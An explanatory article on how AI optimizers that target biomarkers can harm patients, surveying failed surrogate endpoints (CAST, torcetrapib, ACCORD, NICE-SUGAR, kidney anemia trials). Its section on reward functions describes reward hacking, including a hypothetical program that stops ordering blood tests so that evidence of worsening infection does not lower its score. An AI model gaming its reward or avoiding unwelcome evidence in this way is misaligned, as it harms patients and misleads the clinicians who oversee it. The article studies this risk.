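# Risks of AI optimizers pursuing biomarker targets in personalized health management

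## What are biomarkers, surrogate endpoints and AI optimizers?

A biomarker is a measured characteristic of the body, such as blood pressure, blood glucose or cholesterol. Doctors have long used biomarkers to guide treatment, and software now does part of that work. An AI optimizer is software that chooses or recommends actions because it predicts that they will improve a specified measure. In personalized health management, the actions are drugs, doses, meals, exercise and sleep, and the measure is usually a biomarker, because biomarkers respond within minutes or weeks, while a longer or better life takes years to observe. The danger is that an action can improve the biomarker without helping the person. This happened well before AI, when doctors prescribed drugs that corrected a measurement but raised the death rate.

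### Blood pressure, stroke and a number to aim for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish joint definitions of these terms. Their Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a biomarker as an indicator of normal processes, disease or the body's response to a treatment. Measures of how a person feels, functions or survives are classed as clinical outcomes instead. For example, blood pressure is a biomarker, while a stroke and the paralysis or death that may follow it are clinical outcomes.

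The distinction is easy to miss with blood pressure because most people know that high blood pressure is bad. Lowering it is worthwhile because trials have shown that this reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) points out that the reduction in blood pressure does not in itself improve physical functioning or quality of life.

An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that researchers analyse to answer a trial's question. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that they use in place of a clinical outcome to judge whether a treatment works. For example, a trial of a blood pressure drug relies on a surrogate endpoint if it compares patients' blood pressure but doesn't count strokes. A surrogate endpoint is one kind of proxy, which is any measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure.

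A target is the value or range of a biomarker that a person or system tries to reach. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure, gives an overall treatment goal below 130/80 mm Hg for adults. The 130 refers to systolic pressure, the pressure while the heart contracts, and "below 130" is the running example here. The guideline makes separate allowances for people who are pregnant, need institutional care or have a limited predicted lifespan. Setting a target therefore means deciding whom to treat and how far, and the right decision can differ between people with identical readings.

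### Predicting risk, monitoring treatment, serving as the goal

People use the same blood pressure reading for three purposes, and evidence that it works well for one does not show that it works well for the others.

One use of a biomarker is to predict risk. Across a population, people with higher blood pressure have more strokes, so a reading helps to estimate who is more likely to have one. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* (Gosho, Nagashima and Sato, 2012) explains that such prognostic biomarkers separate patients who will do well from those who will do badly, whichever treatment they receive, but cannot guide the choice of treatment.

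Biomarkers can also be measured repeatedly to monitor a disease or a treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Monitoring Biomarker* (2016) lists clotting tests for people who take the blood thinner warfarin, and liver enzymes for people who take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. The liver enzymes are measured to detect harm from methotrexate, and improving them is not the goal of the treatment.

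A biomarker can also be the goal by which someone judges success. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses biomarkers this way in a payment test. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes the ten-year test, which starts in July 2026 and covers organizations that use technology to help manage chronic disease. Full payment depends on patients reaching targets. CMS's example target for high blood pressure is a fall of 10 mm Hg in systolic pressure or a final value below 130. In the first year, at least half of an organization's patients must meet all their targets for it to receive full payment. If only 40 percent do, it earns 80 percent of the full amount.

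CMS calls payments tied to blood pressure, weight, cholesterol and long-term blood sugar "outcome-aligned payments", although the FDA-NIH vocabulary does not class blood pressure as a clinical outcome. In a blog post, CMS (2025) reasoned that organizations paid this way "succeed by keeping people healthy". That is true only to the extent that those biomarkers are good goals. CMS also plans to monitor insurance claims and clinical data for excessive treatment, and may expel organizations that persistently overtreat.

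A biomarker can be a good predictor of an outcome but a bad goal. Prediction requires only that the two correlate across people, but a goal also requires that changing the biomarker, by the particular means used, changes the outcome. For example, tobacco-stained fingers predict lung cancer, but cleaning them does not prevent it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) calls correlation across individuals "necessary but not sufficient". Its example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats that predict sudden death but markedly increased mortality. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment worsens the outcome.

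Blood pressure is far better supported as a surrogate, since randomized trials have tested what happens when drugs lower it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group accepts it as a validated surrogate for stroke, heart attack and mortality. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, pooled 18 trials and found that a large enough fall in pressure predicted fewer strokes, but they could not estimate how large a fall would predict fewer deaths from all causes. This doesn't show that the drugs fail to save lives, because deaths from all causes include many that blood pressure hardly influences, which makes a benefit harder to detect. A biomarker is a surrogate for a particular outcome, not for "health" in general, and a target with good support for stroke may have weaker support for survival.

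### Why managing one person means relying on proxies

It would be better to target strokes and deaths directly than to target a biomarker. Researchers can do this, but it is very expensive. Lassere and colleagues, who excluded trials with fewer than five strokes in a treatment group, pooled trials that enrolled between 825 and 17,354 people each and had average lengths of about one to eight years. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2020) explains in *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* that a trial measuring blood pressure needs far fewer people, because every participant has a blood pressure to measure while only a few will have a heart attack.

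Someone who manages a single person's health has a sample of one. Take a person with a 7.5 percent risk of a cardiovascular event over the next ten years, the threshold at which the American Heart Association recommends earlier drug treatment for people with blood pressure at or above 130/80. Suppose a drug would cut this risk to 5 percent, which would be an excellent result. The chance of having no event in those ten years is 92.5 percent without the drug and 95 percent with it, so a decade of observation gives almost no information about whether the drug worked for this person. Death is even less useful as feedback because nobody can adjust the treatment afterwards. A glucose reading, by contrast, arrives in minutes and can change the next dose of insulin.

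The argument is weaker for clinical outcomes that can be observed quickly. A patient can report pain, dizziness or low mood this week, and such reports measure how the person feels directly, without a biomarker. The ACCESS test itself uses questionnaires for chronic pain and depression. Proxies are unavoidable for survival and for rare, late events, but much easier to avoid when measuring the daily burden of a treatment.

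Home measurements often add a second gap, between the reading and the biomarker. The American Heart Association advises against relying on smartwatches and other cuffless devices for accurate blood pressure until they become more precise. An optimizer that works from a watch therefore uses the watch's estimate as a proxy for blood pressure, and blood pressure as a proxy for the risk of stroke.

### How an AI optimizer works

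An AI optimizer measures a biomarker, predicts how each available action would change it, takes the action with the best predicted result, and then repeats the process. For someone whose systolic blood pressure averages 142 mm Hg, the program might compare adding a second drug, raising the dose of the current one, and starting a low-salt diet. It would pick the option with the largest predicted drop, then use the next month's readings to choose again.

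*Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ryzhov and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of this kind, developed from the records of 16,665 patients in New York. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a score it receives after each action. At every visit, the version for blood pressure used the patient's age, sex, laboratory values and recent prescriptions to select from ten classes of blood pressure drug and their combinations. Its score was the fall in systolic pressure since the previous visit, or zero if the pressure was below 120 both times. The score did not include strokes, side effects or deaths. Training aimed to maximize the sum of these scores.

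The program chose the same treatment as the clinician at 82.9 percent of visits. For the other visits, Zheng and colleagues estimated that systolic pressure would exceed 140 mm Hg at 16 percent under the program and 27 percent under the clinicians, although the average pressure differed by only 0.58 mm Hg. The team could not observe the effects of the program's prescriptions, so it averaged the results of similar visits at which clinicians had prescribed the same treatment. Averaging smooths away high readings, which probably explains much of the gap between 16 and 27 percent, so even the improvement in the biomarker is uncertain.

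Designers can choose a target closer to the real goal than a biomarker. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) compared treatment plans for high blood pressure by quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by how good they are. Those years take too long to observe for a program to learn from them directly, so a model that links treatment to later disease has to estimate them. The estimate is still a proxy, and its errors may be harder to see.

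How much damage a bad choice can do depends on how much control the software has. At the lowest level, the software gives advice, and a patient or clinician decides and acts. Zheng and colleagues proposed this role for their program, which would make suggestions to physicians. Under action with approval, the software prepares a change, such as a new dose, and carries it out once a person confirms it. Under closed-loop control, the software measures, decides and acts repeatedly without a person approving each action.

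Real services do not always fit into one category. CMS describes "technology-led, clinician-supervised" care, in which software delivers treatment under a clinician's oversight. If the clinician confirms each change, this is action with approval. If the clinician only reviews a summary every few months, it is much closer to closed-loop control. Moving towards closed-loop control removes delay, which is useful for something that changes as fast as glucose, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice that a patient looks unwell despite good readings.

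### Reward functions, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A program's reward function is the formula that scores its results during training, and it defines what the program learns to pursue. In principle, the formula could score only survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that received +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died. Because such a score comes only once, at the end, the program needs many more cases to learn from, and it is hard to work out which of many decisions led to the result. Some designers have therefore added intermediate rewards based on clinical measurements. They use biomarkers for much the same reason that drug trial researchers do: the outcome itself comes too late and too rarely.

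Reward hacking means scoring well on the specified reward while failing at what the designers wanted. It can happen without ill intent when the reward formula differs from the goal and the optimizer searches enough to find the difference. In a hypothetical medical case from Riachi and colleagues, a program that decides which tests to order may stop suggesting regular blood tests, because evidence of a worsening infection would lower its score.

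Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions, and let J(π) be the total reward that the policy can expect, counted either by the proxy or by the true goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) while J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

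Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the true outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when policies can involve chance, this can be ruled out only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant reward gives good and bad results the same score. A reward built on blood pressure is therefore hackable in principle. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the existence of such a pair of policies does not settle whether the policy that training produces does good or harm.

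Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. Researchers often treat reward hacking as a case of this law, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). An earlier paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), offers one explanation of why the measure becomes less reliable. A proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing policy produces. Optimizing the proxy creates a new policy, which leads to other situations, where the correlation can break down. In the running example, the existing policy is ordinary medical care, under which lower blood pressure goes with fewer strokes. A program that searches through doses and drug combinations that doctors seldom use may go beyond the cases in which anyone has observed that association.

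Anyone who gives an optimizer a biomarker target therefore needs to know when improving the biomarker fails to help the person, and whether an AI would detect that failure. Detection is difficult if, for example, the system measures only blood pressure, because the reading can fall in the same way in a patient the drug protects and in a patient it harms.

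## Which treatments improved a measurement and raised the death rate?

Several treatments have improved a biomarker while raising the number of patients who died. Researchers discovered this in randomized trials that counted deaths as well as biomarker readings. The best-documented case comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group uses as an example of how a biomarker can mislead. Later trials found excess deaths with a drug that raised "good" cholesterol and with treatment that lowered blood glucose close to normal. Trials of higher hemoglobin targets in kidney disease also found harm, although the clearest harm in the largest trial was stroke rather than death.

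### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

An extra heartbeat, or ventricular premature beat, occurs when the heart's main pumping chambers contract too early. Researchers monitored the heartbeats of 1,739 male heart attack survivors for an hour. Over the next five years, the rate of sudden coronary death was 25 percent among men with certain patterns of extra beats, such as several in a row, and 6 percent among men with none.

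By the 1980s doctors had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these beats very effectively. The cardiologist Michael Lauer explains in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors reasoned that because extra beats mean a higher risk of sudden death, drugs that removed them should reduce that risk. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, and many thought a trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious. Yet DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that earlier trials had not shown that the drugs prevented sudden death.

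The evidence in the drugs' favor was weak. In Sensible Medicine, the physician David Rind recalls that specialists at his hospital in the late 1980s treated dangerous heart rhythms by trying one drug after another until they found one that suppressed the rhythm in the laboratory. Patients for whom they found such a drug lived longer than patients for whom they did not. Rind, then a trainee, asked how the specialists knew they weren't just identifying people who would have lived longer anyway.

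The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, eligible patients had survived a heart attack and had hearts that pumped less strongly than normal. They also had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them.

During a run-in period, patients tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They entered the main trial only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80 percent and their runs of consecutive extra beats by at least 90 percent. The investigators then randomly assigned them to continue with that drug or take a matching placebo. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had started the run-in and 1,727 (75 percent) had qualified for the main trial.

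This design tested the biomarker under favorable conditions, since everyone in the main trial had already shown the response doctors were looking for. It also dealt with Rind's objection, because both the drug group and the placebo group included only people whose extra beats a drug could suppress. Any difference in survival therefore had to come from chance or the drugs.

The investigators expected a benefit. DeMets and Friedman report that the investigators planned to randomize 4,400 patients, enough to detect a 30 percent fall in sudden deaths, and chose a one-tailed statistical test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The trial's independent monitoring board, which reviewed results while the trial was running, asked for stronger evidence before anyone declared a benefit. It also set a boundary for harm, although its members did not expect to need it.

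In September 1988 the board saw results for two groups labeled only X and Y, with 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board decided not to find out which group was taking the drugs, because there were so few deaths and the trial was meant to study long-term use. Late reports from the clinics changed the figures for that date to 10 and 22, a much smaller gap, so the evidence for stopping the trial in September would have weakened afterwards.

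By April 1989 the evidence was much stronger. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, compared with 22 among 725 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs, although only about 15 percent of the expected events had occurred.

### Did 63 patients die, or 56?

The final analysis of encainide and flecainide covered 755 patients on the drugs and 743 on placebo, with an average follow-up of 10 months. The result is usually summarized as 63 events on the drugs against 26 on placebo, but secondary sources disagree on whether these were all deaths or included resuscitated cardiac arrests. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research for doctors, reports them as deaths. Denes, Gillis and colleagues, who worked with the CAST investigators, report them as deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests in *Prevalence, characteristics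 and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (1991). Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* labels the corresponding percentages, 8.3 and 3.5, as death or cardiac arrest in one place and as mortality in another.

The answer is in a table in the trial's 1991 final report. DeMets and Friedman reprint the table in modified form. Its totals include people whom doctors revived after their hearts stopped.

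| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 56 | 25 |
| Cardiac arrests with resuscitation | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The confusion probably began with the 1991 report, whose abstract describes all 89 patients as having died. DeMets and Friedman make the same mistake in their text, though their table is correct. If only deaths are counted, 7.4 percent of patients died on the drugs and 3.4 percent on placebo. The drugs roughly doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 25 people who took them. The correction slightly changes the estimated harm but does not affect the conclusion.

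### Why nobody had noticed

Doctors had little chance of discovering this from their own patients. Fainting, heart failure, angina and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. A patient on encainide could have an excellent heart recording and feel no worse than before until the day of a fatal arrhythmia. Doctors could then easily attribute the death to the patient's heart disease.

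Denes and colleagues found that CAST patients who started with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die or have a cardiac arrest if they were on the drugs, but found no such relation on placebo. This suggests that doctors could not assume the link between extra beats and death, seen in heart attack survivors in general, held for the particular patients they were treating. It does not overturn the older studies that found the link, because CAST admitted only people who responded to the drugs, and few people in the placebo group died.

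*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the drugs' manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial's results came out. Multiplying that number by the excess death rate in the trial would not show how many people the drugs killed, because many of the 200,000 had other rhythm problems and some had never had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors have extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

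Maloney also points to the opposite error, undervaluing a helpful drug. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drugs, had improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. Someone who ranked drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats could therefore have preferred encainide to a beta blocker, even though encainide killed people.

### Moricizine and the first two weeks

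Moricizine suppressed extra beats less well than the other two drugs, so fewer patients in CAST had received it, and the early results slightly favored it. The investigators continued with moricizine alone in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they now sought patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, who had weaker hearts and had suffered a heart attack within the previous 90 days. The new protocol also allowed a higher dose.

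The CAST-II investigators also randomized patients from the first day of a two-week run-in. In the first trial, everyone had taken a drug during the run-in, so there was no placebo group for comparison. The death rate in those weeks seemed higher than expected, but nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible.

Most of the harm appeared in the first two weeks of treatment. Of 665 patients who started moricizine, 17 died or had a cardiac arrest in that period, compared with 3 of 660 who received a placebo or no treatment. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators stopped CAST-II early because of the deaths in the first two weeks and because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely.

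A trial that randomized only people who had already responded to moricizine would have missed most of this harm. That matters for any doctor or program that tries several drugs and keeps the one with the best effect on a biomarker. The search exposes the patient to every drug tried, and a patient who dies in the first week provides no biomarker reading that would count against the drug.

### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

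Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, while people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer, so HDL cholesterol is nicknamed "good cholesterol". NEJM Journal Watch notes that low HDL remains a risk factor even in people whose LDL is low because they take a statin. Raising HDL therefore looked like the next step after statins.

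Pfizer developed a drug, torcetrapib, that raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. Its ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes. All of them took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25 percent, both large changes in the desired direction.

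The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years. They stopped after a median of 550 days because more people were dying on torcetrapib, NEJM Journal Watch reports. *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (Medical Xpress, 2007) reports 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it at that point. Some accounts still quote these figures, but the final counts were 93 and 59. Major cardiovascular events, which the drug was supposed to prevent, rose by about 25 percent.

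The excess deaths were hard to predict. Medical Xpress reports that only a month earlier, the monitoring board had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop the study. In the end, about one extra person died for every 220 who took torcetrapib, far too few for a doctor to notice in an ordinary practice. In an editorial published with the results, Daniel Rader called the announcement a surprise and a severe blow to hopes for this class of drugs.

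Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg, which was the first suspected cause of the excess deaths. However, the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. This comparison was not randomized, so it does not completely rule out blood pressure as a cause. Deaths from causes other than cardiovascular disease also increased, and the cause of the excess deaths remained uncertain.

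The ILLUMINATE trial shows that adding more biomarkers does not necessarily make a target safe. A program that aimed to both raise HDL and lower LDL would have rated torcetrapib even more highly than one that looked at HDL alone.

### Lower glucose in type 2 diabetes

CAST and ILLUMINATE tested particular drugs. Other trials randomized patients to a target and let doctors choose how to reach it, which is more like giving an AI optimizer a number to aim for.

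Diabetes treatment usually targets a level of HbA1c, the share of hemoglobin in the blood that has glucose attached. HbA1c reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months, and is below about 6 percent in a healthy person. People with diabetes have more heart attacks and strokes when their HbA1c is higher, so many doctors expected that lowering it to a normal level would help, or at worst make no difference.

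The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial compared two HbA1c targets in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of cardiovascular disease. Half had a target below 6.0 percent and half had a target of 7.0 to 7.9 percent. Doctors could use any combination of available drugs, including insulin. After a year, the median HbA1c was 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group, so the intensive treatment lowered the biomarker as intended.

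The investigators ended the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years, because 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22 percent higher with intensive treatment (95 percent confidence interval, 1 to 46 percent): 5 percent of the intensive group died, compared with 4 percent of the standard group. A doctor who treated 100 such patients intensively for 3.5 years would expect about one extra death, but could not tell which death the treatment had caused.

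Although some outcomes got worse, the intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks (186 against 235). The trial's main outcome, which combined nonfatal heart attacks, nonfatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, did not differ clearly between the groups. Tracking only nonfatal heart attacks would have made the treatment look like a success, even though they are a clinical outcome and not a biomarker.

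Two other large trials did not reproduce the excess deaths. ADVANCE (2008) followed 11,140 people for a median of five years. Average HbA1c in the intensive group reached 6.5 percent, almost as low as in ACCORD, and 498 people in that group died, compared with 533 in the standard group. The Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial, or VADT (2009), followed 1,791 US veterans and recorded 102 deaths with intensive treatment and 95 with standard treatment.

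VADT was small, and its confidence interval, from 19 percent fewer deaths to 42 percent more, easily includes ACCORD's 22 percent increase. ADVANCE is much harder to reconcile with ACCORD, because its interval runs from 17 percent fewer deaths to only 6 percent more. *Intensive glucose control and macrovascular outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (Turnbull et al., 2009) combined these three trials with an older British one and found 9 percent fewer major cardiovascular events with intensive treatment, but no clear effect on deaths.

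ACCORD's excess deaths may have been partly due to chance. The ACCORD strategy may also have been dangerous in a way that the ADVANCE strategy was not, since ACCORD's doctors lowered glucose faster, used more drugs at once and treated patients with more advanced disease. Dangerously low blood glucose was about three times as common in ACCORD's intensive group, but it could account for few of the deaths, according to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of a later analysis.

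The same analysis found that intensive treatment raised the risk of death only among people whose average HbA1c stayed above about 7 percent despite the treatment. These patients may have been sicker to begin with, or the repeated attempts to lower their glucose may have harmed them, so the result does not show that treating them more aggressively would have been safe. An optimizer that missed its target in such a patient would normally add treatment, which could raise the patient's risk of death.

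Doctors also disagreed on what to do with the result. *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, a commentary written soon after the trial, argued that the result should not greatly change the usual approach of lowering glucose as far as was safely possible. But ACCORD's investigators had also tried to lower glucose safely. They had reviewed the safety data during the trial and still could not say what was killing people.

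### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Critically ill people often have high blood glucose, even without diabetes, and those with higher glucose are more likely to die. A 2001 randomized trial of 1,548 patients in Leuven, Belgium, most of them recovering from surgery, also supported lowering glucose. In the trial, using insulin to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL cut deaths in intensive care from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. Many hospitals adopted tight glucose control as a result.

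NICE-SUGAR, a much larger trial published in 2009, randomized 6,104 patients in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. The glucose target was 81 to 108 mg/dL in the intensive group and 180 mg/dL or less in the conventional group. Average glucose was 115 mg/dL in the intensive group and 144 mg/dL in the conventional group. Within 90 days, 829 patients (27.5 percent) in the intensive group had died, compared with 751 (24.9 percent) in the conventional group, which is about one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively. Severe low blood glucose affected 6.8 percent of the intensive group and 0.5 percent of the conventional group.

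This trial's full name is Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation. Hospital staff followed insulin-dosing algorithms on a secure website and adjusted the infusions themselves, so the software gave advice but did not have closed-loop control. It was also far simpler than a program that learns from data.

Both groups in NICE-SUGAR used the website's algorithms, so the trial compared two glucose targets rather than software with doctors. It shows that a carefully designed algorithm can guide staff towards a harmful target, not that software killed patients. Staff could see each glucose reading and correct a low one, but they couldn't tell from the readings that the target itself was too low.

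More precise insulin dosing may remove much of the danger of tight glucose control. In TGC-Fast, a trial of 9,230 intensive care patients in Belgium published in 2023, a computer algorithm guided dosing for the patients with a tight target. Severe low blood glucose occurred in 1.0 percent of them and 0.7 percent of patients with a looser target, and death rates at 90 days were nearly equal, at 10.5 and 10.1 percent. The comparison with NICE-SUGAR is imperfect because doctors in TGC-Fast also held back early intravenous feeding and their patients were less likely to die. Even with the algorithm, tight control was not useful, since these patients did not leave intensive care any sooner.

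### Higher hemoglobin in kidney disease

Hemoglobin carries oxygen in red blood cells. Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of these cells, so people with failing kidneys often become anemic. Manufactured versions of the hormone can correct the anemia. In dialysis records, patients with higher hemoglobin lived longer, so it seemed natural to raise everyone's hemoglobin to normal instead of only partly correcting the anemia.

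Three trials tested higher targets. The Normal Hematocrit trial set its target for hematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, which rises and falls with hemoglobin.

| Trial | Patients | Higher target and comparison | Deaths, higher target against comparison | Another harm, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,233 people on dialysis with heart disease | Hematocrit of 42 percent against 30 percent | 183 against 150 | Clots where the dialysis needles enter: 39 against 29 percent |
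| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 people with kidney disease, not on dialysis | Hemoglobin of 13.5 against 11.3 g/dL | 52 against 36 | Hospital stays for heart failure: 64 against 47 patients |
| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 people with diabetes and kidney disease, not on dialysis | Hemoglobin of 13 g/dL against placebo, with the drug as a rescue below 9 | 412 against 395 | Strokes: 101 against 53 patients |

Unlike CAST and ILLUMINATE, none of these trials firmly establishes on its own that the higher target increased deaths. The investigators stopped the Normal Hematocrit trial early, when a benefit had become very unlikely and the results were close to showing harm. In CHOIR, the difference in deaths could have been due to chance, but the combined count of deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure was clearly greater in the higher-target group, at 125 against 97. *Mortality and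 target haemoglobin concentrations in anaemic patients with chronic kidney disease treated with erythropoietin* (Phrommintikul et al., 2007) pooled nine trials that came before TREAT and estimated that higher targets raised the risk of death by 17 percent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 35 percent.

TREAT was larger than the other two trials combined and found almost no difference in deaths. But the drug nearly doubled the share of patients who had a stroke, from 2.6 to 5.0 percent. A system that judged the drug by survival alone would have missed an outcome that many people fear as much as death. Fewer patients on the drug needed blood transfusions, 297 compared with 496. Some patients might accept a higher risk of stroke to avoid transfusions and others would not, so even a complete list of the effects would not have given one correct target for everyone.

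In the Normal Hematocrit trial, patients with a higher hematocrit were less likely to die within each group, yet the group assigned the higher target had more deaths. Someone who looked only at the patients' records would have concluded that the target should go up, even from the records of the high-target group. Healthier patients may respond better to the drug, which would make a high hematocrit a sign of better health rather than its cause. It took random assignment to show that aiming higher did not help. A program trained on ordinary medical records learns from this kind of association, and more records of the same kind would only increase its confidence in the wrong conclusion.

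### How often do surrogates fail?

These trials cannot show how often treatments that improve a biomarker fail to help patients, because doctors remember them for their failures. A textbook chapter on surrogate endpoints is much more likely to discuss CAST than a trial in which a drug lowered blood pressure and, as expected, prevented strokes. Lauer's account for the NIH notes that many drugs that lower cholesterol also reduce the risk of stroke, heart attack or early death. Even in ILLUMINATE, both groups took a statin, a drug whose effect on cholesterol is accompanied by fewer heart attacks. Calculating a failure rate would require a list of all treatments that improved a given biomarker, and trials that measured each one's effect on patients.

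The effect sizes also need some caution because investigators stopped most of these trials early. Stopping a trial when the results look bad tends to exaggerate the harm, because a trial is more likely to stop during a run of bad luck. Early counts can also be unstable. The difference in CAST's September 1988 figures shrank from sixfold to twofold after late reports came in. DeMets and Friedman defend the decision to stop CAST the following April, since waiting for a quarter or half of the expected deaths would have harmed more patients. But they also note that if a trial stops too soon, doctors who are not yet convinced may go on prescribing the drug.

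There is also a bias toward undercounting these failures, because a surrogate's failure becomes known only if somebody runs a large trial that counts deaths. Many doctors opposed such a trial for encainide and flecainide because they were sure the drugs saved lives. If they had prevailed, the two drugs would probably have kept their reputation, since they did suppress the extra heartbeats. Some treatments in use today may never have been tested this way, and good readings from the people who take them cannot show whether they would pass.

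## How can a treatment improve a marker and still harm the patient?

A treatment usually does more than change the biomarker being tracked. Encainide suppressed extra heartbeats, but it also affected the heart in other ways, and a patient's survival depended on the combined effects. In the simplest case, a treatment improves the biomarker but harms patients because the benefit from that improvement is smaller than the harm from its other effects. Statisticians have worked out conditions that rule this out, but checking them requires data on the outcome itself, which the biomarker was meant to replace.

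### Adding up a treatment's effects

A treatment's effect on an outcome has two parts:

change in outcome = (change in biomarker × effect per unit of biomarker) + off-pathway effect

A treatment can improve a biomarker and still harm the patient if it has a harmful off-pathway effect, which is an effect on the outcome that does not pass through the biomarker. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent risk of death. A drug lowers a biomarker by 2 units, which reduces the risk by 2 percentage points, 1 for each unit. But the drug is also toxic, which adds 3 points. The patient's risk rises to 10 − 2 + 3 = 11 percent, even though lowering the biomarker helped.

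Now suppose a second drug lowers the biomarker by only 1 unit but is not toxic. It would cut the risk to 9 percent, yet anyone who compared the two drugs by the biomarker would choose the first. Nobody could detect the harm from later readings either, because the first drug would lower the biomarker by 2 units whether its toxicity added 3 points of risk or none.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* describes a well-known example of two opposing effects. Researchers suspected that the contraceptive pill causes blood clots, but the pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely. Whether the pill raises or lowers the overall risk of clots depends on the size of both effects. The answer can differ between women because some would be more likely than others to become pregnant without the pill.

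Off-pathway effects depend on the treatment rather than the biomarker, so DeMets, Psaty and Fleming warn in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that evidence for a surrogate with one drug may not apply to another, even within the same class. A new drug, an old drug and a low-salt diet could each lower systolic pressure by 10 mm Hg, but their other effects on the patient would differ.

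### Where the harm comes from

Sometimes a biomarker is a sign of damage and not a cause of it, so changing the biomarker alone does not change the damage. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) gives the example of pregnant women with HIV. Women with fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, because both the cell count and the risk to the baby depend on how much virus the mother carries. A drug that raised the mother's CD4 count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby. The Normal Hematocrit trial may be another example, if a high hematocrit was mainly a sign that a patient was already healthier.

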